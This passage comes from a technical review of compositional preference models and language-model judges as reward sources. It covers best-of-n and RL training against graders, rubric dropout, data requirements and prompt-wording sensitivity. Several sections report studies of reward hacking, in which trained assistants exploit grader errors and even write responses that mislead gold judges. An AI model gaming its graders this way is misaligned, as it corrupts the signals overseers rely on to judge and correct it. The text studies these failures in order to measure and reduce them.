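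Real raters probably fall between these cases. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that its ratings of correctness, completeness and style all loaded heavily on one common factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). Some of that overlap may be genuine, but an error in the common factor could affect all three ratings. Groups of whole reward models have a similar limitation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several of them reduces reward hacking under best-of-n sampling but does not eliminate it.

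### Training against a language model's grades

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses the assistant already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant, so it can reach responses that would almost never appear in a pool of 256. Go and colleagues did not test their models with reinforcement learning. Several studies from 2026 have trained assistants against other kinds of language-model grades.

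The simplest case is a single grade for correctness. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward came from a judge that, much like a factuality rater, estimated how likely a solution was to be correct. It was given the problem and the solution, but not the right answer. With a one-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 2%. With the strongest judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be exploited less deeply during training (a rank correlation of −0.69 across twelve pairings of judge and trained model).

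Wang also measured how far some of the models had moved by the time they were fooling the judge on a substantial share of wrong answers. The smaller model had moved 5 to 7 nats under a judge with three billion parameters, and the larger one 13 to 16 nats under a judge with seven billion. Best-of-n sampling would need about 400 candidates to move 5 nats and more than a million to move 13. The comparison is loose because the same distance can have different effects under the two methods. Still, a test that ends at 4.5 nats may well end before exploitation begins.

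Scalar scoring also does badly under such training, even with far more data than Go and colleagues had. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy test with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples it had graded. Some of these judges output a score directly, like a scalar reward model. Assistants trained against them earned higher and higher scores from the training judge but lower ones from the gold judge. Giving these judges a rubric written by the gold judge did not solve the problem, so a list of criteria is not enough by itself to make a score robust.

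Other judges in the same study reasoned in writing before they gave a score. After fine-tuning, they agreed with the gold judge only a little better than the direct-scoring judges did, but assistants trained against them earned very high gold scores. Much of this success was false, because the assistants had learned to write responses that misled the gold judge too. The same could happen in any gold-and-proxy experiment, including that of Go and colleagues, so how far a rising gold score can be trusted depends on the gold model.

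### How much of the gain is grading error?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of false gains directly. The researchers trained an assistant with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a grader marked as met. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged whether the responses met them. A new credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

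| Subject | Wrong new credits, weak grader | Wrong new credits, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained assistant's medical answers, the weak grader gave credit that most of the panel rejected in only about 10% of its judgments. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was wrong. The same effect appears in the bell-curve example, where errors that are modest in ordinary responses make up a much larger part of what selection rewards.

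The starting levels alone don't show exploitation, because a grader that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Random mistakes can't easily explain the rise from 39% to 65%, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw almost the same rise when they trained assistants with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They read the flat rates under the strong grader as evidence that better grading reduces hacking without eliminating it. That may be right, but the flat rates could also be mostly ordinary grading error.

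Training with the weak grader still raised the assistant's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. The score then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.316. The weak grader's own scores kept rising, so it was impossible to tell from them that training should have stopped at step 200.

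The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the assistant write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the assistant learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it levelled off or fell once training with the weak grader stopped helping.

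Even accurate grading doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical assistant trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model, once with the rubrics and once without them. Both comparisons produced a clear majority on 432 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it didn't.

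The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on scales from 1 to 7, show where the answers got better and worse.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the balance of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. The physicians' rubrics on HealthBench are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, and on those questions the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, but the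 two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

The preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated, because the instructions for judging without a rubric asked the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No people judged the answers, and the researchers trained only one assistant in each condition. Still, all three panel members rated the trained model lower on accuracy, conciseness and relevance.

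### Planted errors and missing criteria

In most training runs, nobody knows which errors the grader makes, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced a known error in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and they added a bias of 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen surface trait. A model with four billion parameters learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with one of the added biases lowered it to 36.1.

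The model found a bias sooner when the trait the bias rewarded already tended to appear in good responses, because ordinary training then made that trait more common. Raters of named features may well have such biases. GPT-3.5 seemed to rate short answers low on factuality because they lacked detail, and detailed answers are often better. An assistant that learns to give more detail because it improves its answers would also receive undeserved factuality points.

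Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to reduce the reward for such shortcuts. They trained assistants with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a gold judge, also graded the assistants' answers to questions from a different benchmark. For the largest assistant, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Gold scores therefore rose and fell even with explicit criteria, as Gao and colleagues found with scalar models.

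The remedy leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable, but no criterion is rewarded every time. The next table gives the largest assistant's average gold scores between steps 400 and 600, with each run's peak in brackets.

| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
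| None | 28.2% (31.2%) | 50.4% (67.5%) |
| About 30% | 29.2% (30.9%) | 56.8% (69.4%) |
| About 50% | 30.1% (31.5%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |

The peaks are nearly the same, so dropout mainly slows the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the run that left out half of the criteria still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. For the smallest assistant, leaving out half of the medical criteria made no difference to the average. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences are doubtful, but at least one dropout setting beat the full rubric for every size of assistant in both subjects.

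Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time. Leaving them out as a pair raises that to 50%, and this version did better in both subjects and at all three sizes. Another approach is to repair the rubrics before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for poor responses that met every criterion and revise the rubric to catch them. This raised the rubric's accuracy on preference pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%.

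### How far do these results apply to a fixed list?

The rubrics in these training studies differ from a compositional preference model. Their criteria change with each prompt, most have yes-or-no answers, and their weights come from the rubric instead of a regression on people's choices. No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train an assistant against a compositional preference model, so the effects may differ in size for that kind of model.

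The effect of grading errors should carry over, because it doesn't depend on any of these differences. An assistant that earns reward from a language model's ratings will also earn it from the model's mistakes. The errors will differ in detail. Many of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found went to responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, and a broad question about readability has no parts to miss. But judging factuality without a list of the relevant facts is harder than checking for one particular fact.

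A fixed list of features may also be easier to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a generic criterion, such as good organization, appears in the rubrics for many prompts, so a superficial way of satisfying it earns reward on all of them. Every feature in a compositional preference model is generic in this sense. The fitted weights concentrate the reward further. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, four of the fourteen features (helpfulness, detail, factuality and readability) account for 60% of the total absolute weight. In the dropout experiments, a method that shifted weight towards the criteria that best separated an assistant's responses did worse than leaving the weights unchanged, with an average gold score of 27.0% in medicine. But that method kept changing its weights during training, whereas an aggregator's weights stay fixed.

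A fixed list of features seems less prone than rubrics to missing criteria. Go and colleagues' list includes factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and excessive length, which many of the rubrics hardly penalized. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel judged without rubrics, it rated qualities close to a short version of that list. But the right features help only if their weights are large enough.

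A rough calculation with the GPT-3.5 weights shows how much depends on them. This assumes, as a guess, that one point on the panel's scales equals one standard deviation of the matching feature. The trained medical assistant gains 0.25 for detail and loses 0.16 for factuality, 0.08 for relevance and 0.05 for being too long. The total is −0.03, almost a tie, and the separate bonus for length would probably put the trained assistant ahead, since its answers were nearly three times as long. But if the general helpfulness rating fell by as much as the panel's overall rating did, it would subtract another 0.25, and the untrained model would win unless the trained one's answers were almost three standard deviations longer. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether the rater gave the longer, worse answers a lower score for general helpfulness, its broadest rating.

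## How much preference data does it need?

An aggregator with fourteen weights should need far fewer preference pairs than a network with three billion parameters. Go and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by repeating their agreement experiment with training sets of 100 to 10,000 pairs. The experiment fits two models on separate samples and compares their scores. The compositional models agreed more closely as the samples grew, until agreement stabilized at about 500 pairs. The scalar models agreed poorly, especially on small samples.

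Go and colleagues conclude that compositional models "can produce reliable results even with a small amount of data". "Reliable" here can only mean repeatable, because the experiment measures agreement, not accuracy. The paper does not report how accuracy on held-out human labels changes with the number of pairs.

### What 500 pairs can settle

A standard approximation for logistic regression shows roughly where the figure of 500 comes from. Suppose that the features don't overlap and that A has probability p of beating B. If the two responses differ by d on some standardized feature, the pair adds p(1 − p) × d² to the information about that feature's weight. When the odds are nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4. Standardized ratings have a variance of 1, so the difference between two unrelated ratings has a variance of 2, and the average pair adds 1/2. After N pairs the information is N/2,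 and the standard error of the weight is one over its square root:

standard error ≈ 2/√(2N).

We can be fairly sure that a weight differs from zero if its estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. The table applies this test to the weights that Go and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 on HH-RLHF, treating them as the true values.

| Pairs | Standard error | Weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
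| 100 | 0.141 | none |
| 500 | 0.063 | 4 of 14 (helpfulness, detail, factuality, readability) |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 9 of 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 11 of 14 |

Detecting a weight of size w takes about 8/w² preference pairs. Helpfulness, with a weight of 0.246, needs about 132 pairs, while repetitiveness, with a weight of 0.014, needs about 41,000. So 500 pairs are enough to tell that people reward detail, but not whether they mind repetition.

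These figures are too low. Two responses to the same prompt tend to get similar ratings, which makes d smaller. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.5, estimating each weight takes twice as many pairs. Overlap between features also multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. At an R² of 0.8, the factor is five, so estimating the weight for helpfulness takes about 660 pairs instead of 132.

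The compositional models agreed so well at 500 pairs, even though their features overlap a good deal, because the experiment compared scores, which depend mainly on the combined weight of near-duplicate features. If readability and ease of understanding have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight at 500 pairs is about 0.145, but the standard error of their sum is only 0.065.

The same approximation gives a rough prediction for the whole score. Errors in the fourteen weights add a variance of about 14 × 2/N to the score, whether or not the features are correlated. If we guess that any two features have a correlation of 0.5, the published weights give the true part of the score a variance of about 0.94. Two models fitted on separate samples should then have scores that correlate at about 0.77 with 100 pairs each and 0.94 with 500. Suppose one model picks the best of 256 responses,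 and it scores that pick 2.8 standard deviations above average. The other model would score the same pick about 2.2 standard deviations above average with 100 pairs and 2.7 with 500, so using more than 500 pairs could close a gap of only about 0.1.

Developers can also get more information from each pair by choosing which pairs people compare. A pair that people would decide 90 to 10 adds only 0.09 × d², so it takes nearly three such pairs to match one that they would split evenly on. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* applies this principle to reward models in general by asking people about the pairs whose predicted scores are closest. For an aggregator, a near tie is useful only if the ratings differ, because two responses with identical ratings add nothing. The best pairs trade one feature against another, like the two answers about chicken, where one was accurate and the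 other was detailed.

### The ceiling

Using a small formula reduces the amount of data the aggregator needs, but also limits what it can learn. The aggregator can't learn about anything the feature list leaves out, no matter how many preference pairs it is fitted to. Statisticians call this trading variance for bias, because the fitted model varies less from sample to sample but may be systematically wrong.

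According to a textbook result, estimating the k weights of a logistic regression from N labeled pairs raises its average penalty on new pairs by about k/(2N). The penalty is the negative log-probability that scalar models also minimize, and guessing gives 0.693. With fourteen weights, estimation error therefore adds about 0.07 at 100 pairs, 0.014 at 500 and 0.0007 at 10,000. After a few thousand pairs, nearly all of the remaining avoidable error must come from missing features, bad ratings or the restriction to a weighted sum, and more labels can't remove it.

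In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured such a plateau directly. Their program has a language model propose criteria and judge responses by them, then fits a regression to human feedback. They varied the training set from 5 to as many as 640 examples and checked how well the predictions ranked held-out examples. Performance levelled off at about 80 examples on sentence simplification, chatbot helpfulness and code completion. With fewer examples, performance was worse mostly because a regression on so little data has high variance.

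The figures of 80 and 500 are compatible. Ryan and colleagues keep only five criteria by default, and two of their three datasets have graded ratings, which carry more information than a label showing only the winner. They also use partial least squares, a form of regression that suits overlapping features. In its simplest version, each feature's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the human ratings, so near-duplicate features get similar weights.

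The level at which performance plateaued depended on the features. When the program could also draw on 48 existing metrics, its performance plateaued higher on all three datasets, although the extra metrics hurt performance on code completion when there were only 10 or 20 examples. Bravansky and colleagues likewise found that fifty automatic features predicted Reddit votes better than fourteen did. A developer who has reached the plateau should look for better features or a better rater before buying more labels.

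The number of labels can also mislead if the labels come from too few prompts. Ryan and colleagues fitted one set of criteria to 200 runs of an airline-service agent that covered only 25 tasks. Two of the five selected criteria got negative weights, and the program discarded them. The researchers suspect that criteria fitted to so few tasks start to describe the sample itself.

Training a language model to write or apply rubrics takes more data, but the gains also seem to level off early. In *CDRRM*, the average benchmark score was 85.6 with a rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0 with one trained on 12,000. The judge that applies the rubrics stopped improving at about 3,000 examples.

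### When does a scalar model overtake it?

Scalar models start slowly and keep improving for longer. Gao and colleagues found that models of every size tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%.

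Returns diminish for scalar models too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* trained them on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the assistant can move far enough from its ordinary output. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would increase it by about 12%. The paper also proves an upper limit of this form for any method of learning from comparisons, assuming that they are the only source of information about which responses are good. A prompted rater also uses information from its earlier training, which is how the version with helpfulness as its only feature could beat a scalar model without learning anything from the pairs.

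Newer scalar models also start from much better-trained language models. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on parts of MultiPref, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The standard scalar model predicted 71.0% of held-out majority choices when trained on a tenth of the training data (about 580 comparisons after ties are removed) and 70.9% when trained on all of it (about 5,800). Stopping after two training passes instead of three raised these figures to 71.8% and 74.2%. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons evidently doesn't hold for every scalar model.

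On unfamiliar material the same models needed much more data. Their score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 33.2% with a tenth of the data to 52.6% with all of it. A few hundred pairs may therefore be enough for a scalar model that judges responses like those it was trained on, but far too few for one used on new kinds of request. A prompted rater's ability to judge readability or relevance doesn't come from the preference pairs, so a compositional model may keep its advantage for longer on new material. Its weights may still transfer badly, because people have different priorities on Reddit than when using a chatbot.

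The most striking comparison in favour of explicit criteria comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They used 70 preference pairs to find a set of criteria, then gave them to Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as instructions for judging. It scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs.

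Qwen3-8B scored about 74.4% without the criteria, so the 70 pairs account for only the last 6.5 points, and the result doesn't show that they contain as much information as 26 million pairs. The program used the labels to check whether a proposed criterion picked the right response, not to fit weights, and the judge itself determined how to combine the criteria. The result shows how much a capable judge can do with very few labels, but it provides little evidence of how many a regression needs.

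No published study appears to have compared compositional and scalar preference models on the same held-out human choices as the number of training pairs varies, so the number at which the scalar model overtakes the compositional one is unknown. In Go and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 pairs, the compositional model was still well ahead of the scalar model at picking responses on HH-RLHF, though a different scalar model with much more training data was ahead of both. This suggests that the crossover is above 10,000 pairs for a weak rater and an equally weak scalar model. Current models improve both the rater and the scalar model, so the crossover could now be higher or lower.

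### What replaces the labels

A compositional model saves on human labels by making many calls to a language model. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 pairs from each dataset. With two responses per pair and thirteen rated features, rating them all one feature at a time takes

20,000 × 2 × 13 = 520,000 calls.

A developer who stops at 500 pairs needs only 13,000 calls. Using the model later takes more, because every new response needs ratings too. Picking the best of 256 responses to one prompt takes 256 × 13 = 3,328 calls, so four such selections take about as many calls as rating the 500 pairs. For the 100 test prompts of Go and colleagues, this would have taken 332,800 calls. With GPT-3.5 they stopped at the best of 16, which takes 20,800. Their scalar model took up to about 12 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor, but then needed one pass through the network per response.

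Storing the ratings avoids some of this work. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has GPT-4o rate responses for qualities such as sycophancy and creativity, and stores each rating so that it never has to be requested twice. Refitting the weights or trying a different penalty then takes almost no extra work. Stored ratings don't help with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, where nearly every response is new.

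Go and colleagues' prompt template describes the feature before giving the conversation, so the thirteen prompts for a response differ almost from the start. If the conversation came first, a server could process it once and reuse the result for every feature. Changing the order might alter the ratings slightly, so a developer would have to refit the weights.

Asking for all the ratings in one call reduces the number of calls the most, from 520,000 to 40,000 and from 3,328 to 256. Arnaudo and colleagues suggest one call per item as an efficient way to score new texts once the features are known, but warn that such direct scores are prone to bias. As a more reliable alternative, they suggest comparing each new text with a fixed number of texts that already have scores.

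Batching brings back the halo effect, because the rater's earlier scores are in its context when it writes each new one. It can also increase the number of labels needed, by making the features' ratings more correlated. If the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict (R²) rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the factor 1/(1 − R²) would rise from 2 to 5, and estimating that feature's weight with the same precision would take 2.5 times as many labeled pairs. More labels won't help if the ratings no longer measure separate qualities. A sensible compromise is to rate a few hundred responses both separately and in batches, then batch only the features whose ratings hardly change.

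### Choosing which feature labels to buy

The amount of data needed changes if people, rather than a prompted model, label the features. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies which of these labels are worth collecting. In its concept bottleneck model, a small network uses a language model's internal representation of a response to estimate scores for ten concepts, such as correctness and verbosity, along with the uncertainty of each score. A second network uses the prompt to set each concept's weight in the reward. The first network is trained on labels that mark which of two responses is better on a single concept. The system can choose a different concept to have labeled for each pair, such as correctness for one and safety for another.

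The system collects 320 such labels at a time, then retrains. The best rule for choosing them was expected information gain, which favours questions on which plausible versions of the model disagree. For example, if half of the versions give response A a 10% chance of being more correct and half give it 90%, the average is 50%. That average has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.693, while each version has an entropy of 0.325. The gain is the difference, 0.368, and it reflects how much a label would help show which versions are wrong. If every version gives 50%, the gain is zero because the responses are close and a label would not help distinguish between the versions.

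On UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, this rule raised concept accuracy faster than random choice did. Choosing labels where the concept estimates were most uncertain made little difference, perhaps because that rule also selects pairs whose responses are merely close. The extra concept accuracy made the model's explanations more trustworthy, but accuracy at predicting the overall preference was about the same under every rule.

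The test was easy for a bottleneck because the overall preferences depended only on the concepts it used. GPT-4o labeled all ten concepts in a single prompt, and Laguna and colleagues computed each preference as a weighted sum of them. Real human choices can depend on features outside such a list, which limits how accurately a bottleneck can predict them. The advantage also vanished when Laguna and colleagues replaced the representations from Llama 2 with those from Llama 3, which had probably seen UltraFeedback in training and already tracked the concepts closely.

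A developer who uses a prompted rater can avoid buying most feature labels, but still needs to check the ratings. Mu and colleagues used 518 hand-labelled replies to check theirs in Rule Based Rewards. A developer with a similar budget could adapt the method of Laguna and colleagues by rating responses with several versions of each prompt and having people label the cases where the versions disagree. This would miss any mistake that all the versions share, so people should also label some responses chosen at random.

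## How much do the wording of the features and the choice of rater matter?

The ratings in a compositional preference model depend on short feature descriptions, but choosing "is clear and straightforward" over "is easy to understand" should not decide which response wins. Go and colleagues tested this once, in reply to their reviewers. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase all thirteen descriptions and Flan-T5-XL rate responses using the new wording. In the best-of-16 comparison on HH-RLHF, the paraphrased version had a win rate of 71.7% (± 2.3) over five trials, against 74.2% (± 3.4) for the original.

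Go and colleagues conclude that the two rates are not statistically different and that the method is fairly robust to wording. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.3² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.1 points,

so a drop of 2.5 points could easily be chance. But the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 5.5 points to a loss of about 10.5. A test this noisy has a four-in-five chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is at least 11 or 12 points. It does show that the lead over the scalar model wasn't an accident of the original wording, because the paraphrased version still beats that model's 58.8% by 12.9 points, more than three standard errors.

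Two wordings of the features could win equally often even if they led the preference model to pick different responses to half of the prompts. Go and colleagues don't report how often the pick changed. They tried only one set of paraphrases and kept the prompt template, list of features, 1-to-10 scale and rater the same. They also don't state whether they refitted the weights.

Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning as well as the wording. "Is specific enough" became "is detailed and precise", which brings that feature closer to the separate feature for detail. Three others removed a contradiction in the original prompts.

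### Questions that contradict their scales

The original prompt for bias asks whether a reply "is biased or one-sided", but on its scale 10 means "not biased at all". A biased reply will therefore get a high score if the rater answers the question and a low score if it follows the scale. Four other features have the same problem. The paraphrases reversed three of the five questions, so that the one about bias asks whether the reply "presents an objective and impartial perspective", but left the two about failing to consider the user's context and preferences as they were. Because the test changed the wording and fixed the mismatch in some questions at the same time, a benefit from the fixes could have hidden some harm from the rewording.

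Misreading a scale has little effect on the predictions if the rater always misreads it the same way. Suppose a new wording turns each raw rating s into a + b × s. Standardizing the new ratings removes the shift a and the magnitude of b. If b is negative, as when the rater reads the scale backwards and gives 11 − s, every standardized rating changes sign. The regression then gives the feature a weight of the opposite sign, so the predictions stay the same.

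Refitting can correct for a rater that always reads the scale backwards, but inconsistent misreading is much worse. Suppose that correct ratings for bias average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, because most replies aren't biased. If the rater reads the scale backwards for a random one in ten replies, those replies get an average rating of 3. The correlation between the ratings and the correct ones falls to 0.44, because a few very wrong ratings account for most of the spread. Refitting can shrink the weight to limit the harm, but it can't correct the individual ratings that are reversed.

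Language-model raters can read criteria inconsistently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the responses. Every verdict should have flipped, but verdicts flipped for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor reversals, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

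Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers instead, so that 1 meant excellent and the highest number meant terrible. They then converted the scores back and compared them with scores from the normal scale. Language models often give different scores to the same response even when nothing has changed, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice as a baseline. Reversal lowered exact agreement below that baseline in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the only benchmark with a 1-to-10 scale, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 95.6% of the time on the normal scale, but matched it only 62.3% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 74.4% and 58.9%. Exact agreement counts an 8 that becomes a 7 as a mismatch, so many of the changes may be small.

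The effect was usually largest for coherence and relevance, and smallest for whether a summary was consistent with its source. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that ratings depend less on the prompt when the judge can check the criterion against a text. If so, ratings of readability should depend more on the prompt than ratings of factuality do, at least when the rater has the source text.

### Rewording and reordering with newer models

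In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of paraphrases. They gave five language models five wordings of each grading prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The models' repeated runs with the same wording had a kappa of 0.89. People who graded under the same changes of wording reached 0.80.

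The models' ratings were much less consistent when the wording changed. Averaged over the five models, kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence and 0.47 for whether it is correct. It was 0.28 for a general score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, accuracy and depth, which is the task most like that of Go and colleagues. One pair of prompts asked whether a response was "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend", almost the same change that GPT-3.5 made to "easy to understand". Kappa for that feature was 0.31, even though the only options were yes and no.

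These figures overstate the problem for a compositional preference model. Kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement, which is too strict for a ten-point scale. It also falls when a new wording raises every rating by one point, although such a shift doesn't change which response the model ranks higher. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, so some of the paraphrases probably differed slightly in meaning.

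*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to best-of-n sampling because it measures how often the winner changed. The prompts described each score from 1 to 5, and the order of the descriptions varied. If order had no effect, a judge would pick the option in each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. With four candidates per prompt, averaging over ten balanced orders gave a different winner from the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for the judge with the weakest preference for any position, the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

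The order of the criteria also mattered when one prompt asked for several scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Go and colleagues avoid this by asking about one feature at a time. A developer who batches features to make fewer model calls would still face the problem, but keeping the list in a fixed order helps because standardizing the scores removes any shift that is the same for every response.

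### Changing the prompts or the rater after fitting

A developer fits the weights to ratings produced by particular prompts, so even a small later edit to a prompt may make the weights wrong. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully paraphrased prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check.

A uniform shift in ratings is harmless if every response is rated with the new prompt, but not if the developer compares new ratings with stored ones. With the GPT-3.5 weights, a prompt that raised ratings by one point for both detail and factuality would give every newly rated response a 0.17 advantage over the stored ones. A wider spread of ratings gives a feature more influence than it had when the weights were fitted. Reversal is the worst case, because a quality that used to lower a response's score then raises it. Recomputing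 the averages and standard deviations fixes the first two problems, but a reversal also requires new weights.

Changing the rater can alter every feature at once. The table compares some of the weights that Go and colleagues fitted on HH-RLHF using each of their two raters.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
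| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Fails to consider context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few features. The rank correlation is only 0.27 across all fourteen features but 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and context, so the description is fair if those three are the exceptions. These three matter because they include the largest weight in each model. Sampling error can't explain the differences, since with 10,000 pairs a weight has a standard error of about 0.014, or 0.03 if its feature overlaps heavily with others, and the weight on context differs by 0.377 between the models.

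The same people made the choices in both cases, so the weights can't be a direct measure of what people value. A reader would conclude from the GPT-3.5 column that people care most about helpfulness, and from the other column that they care most about context. Length is a useful check because a program counts the tokens, so the values don't depend on the rater. The weight on length still changes because it depends on the ratings of the other features, which have changed.

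A rating can be useful even when its weight is low. Helpfulness has a weight of only 0.037 with Flan-T5-XL, yet the version with helpfulness as its only feature won 70.7% of its comparisons. Flan-T5-XL's rating for context probably reflects much of the same general impression of quality, so using both adds little to the regression.

Suppose a developer switches from Flan-T5-XL to GPT-3.5 as the rater but keeps the old weights. Response A is one standard deviation more readable than response B, B is one standard deviation better on context, and they tie on everything else. With weights fitted to GPT-3.5, A has a 54% chance of being preferred. With the old weights, it has a 37% chance, so the predicted preference switches to B. A provider may force such a change on developers by retiring a hosted model version.

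### Do larger raters help?

Go and colleagues compared Flan-T5 raters from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, with the training data fixed at 10,000 pairs. Both the win rate and the agreement with a DeBERTa reference model rose steadily with rater size. They plot these gains but don't give the values. They expect the trend to continue with larger raters.

Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of model with Rule Based Rewards, where the rater answers yes-or-no questions about a reply. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the smallest was trained with roughly a hundred-thousandth as much computing power. The first four rows below show accuracy on the 518 hand-labelled replies. The last two show how often the final reward, with fitted weights, scored a flawed reply above the ideal one.

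| | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Reply says it can't comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Reply adds content to a refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Reply is judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusals | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ranking errors, harmless requests | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

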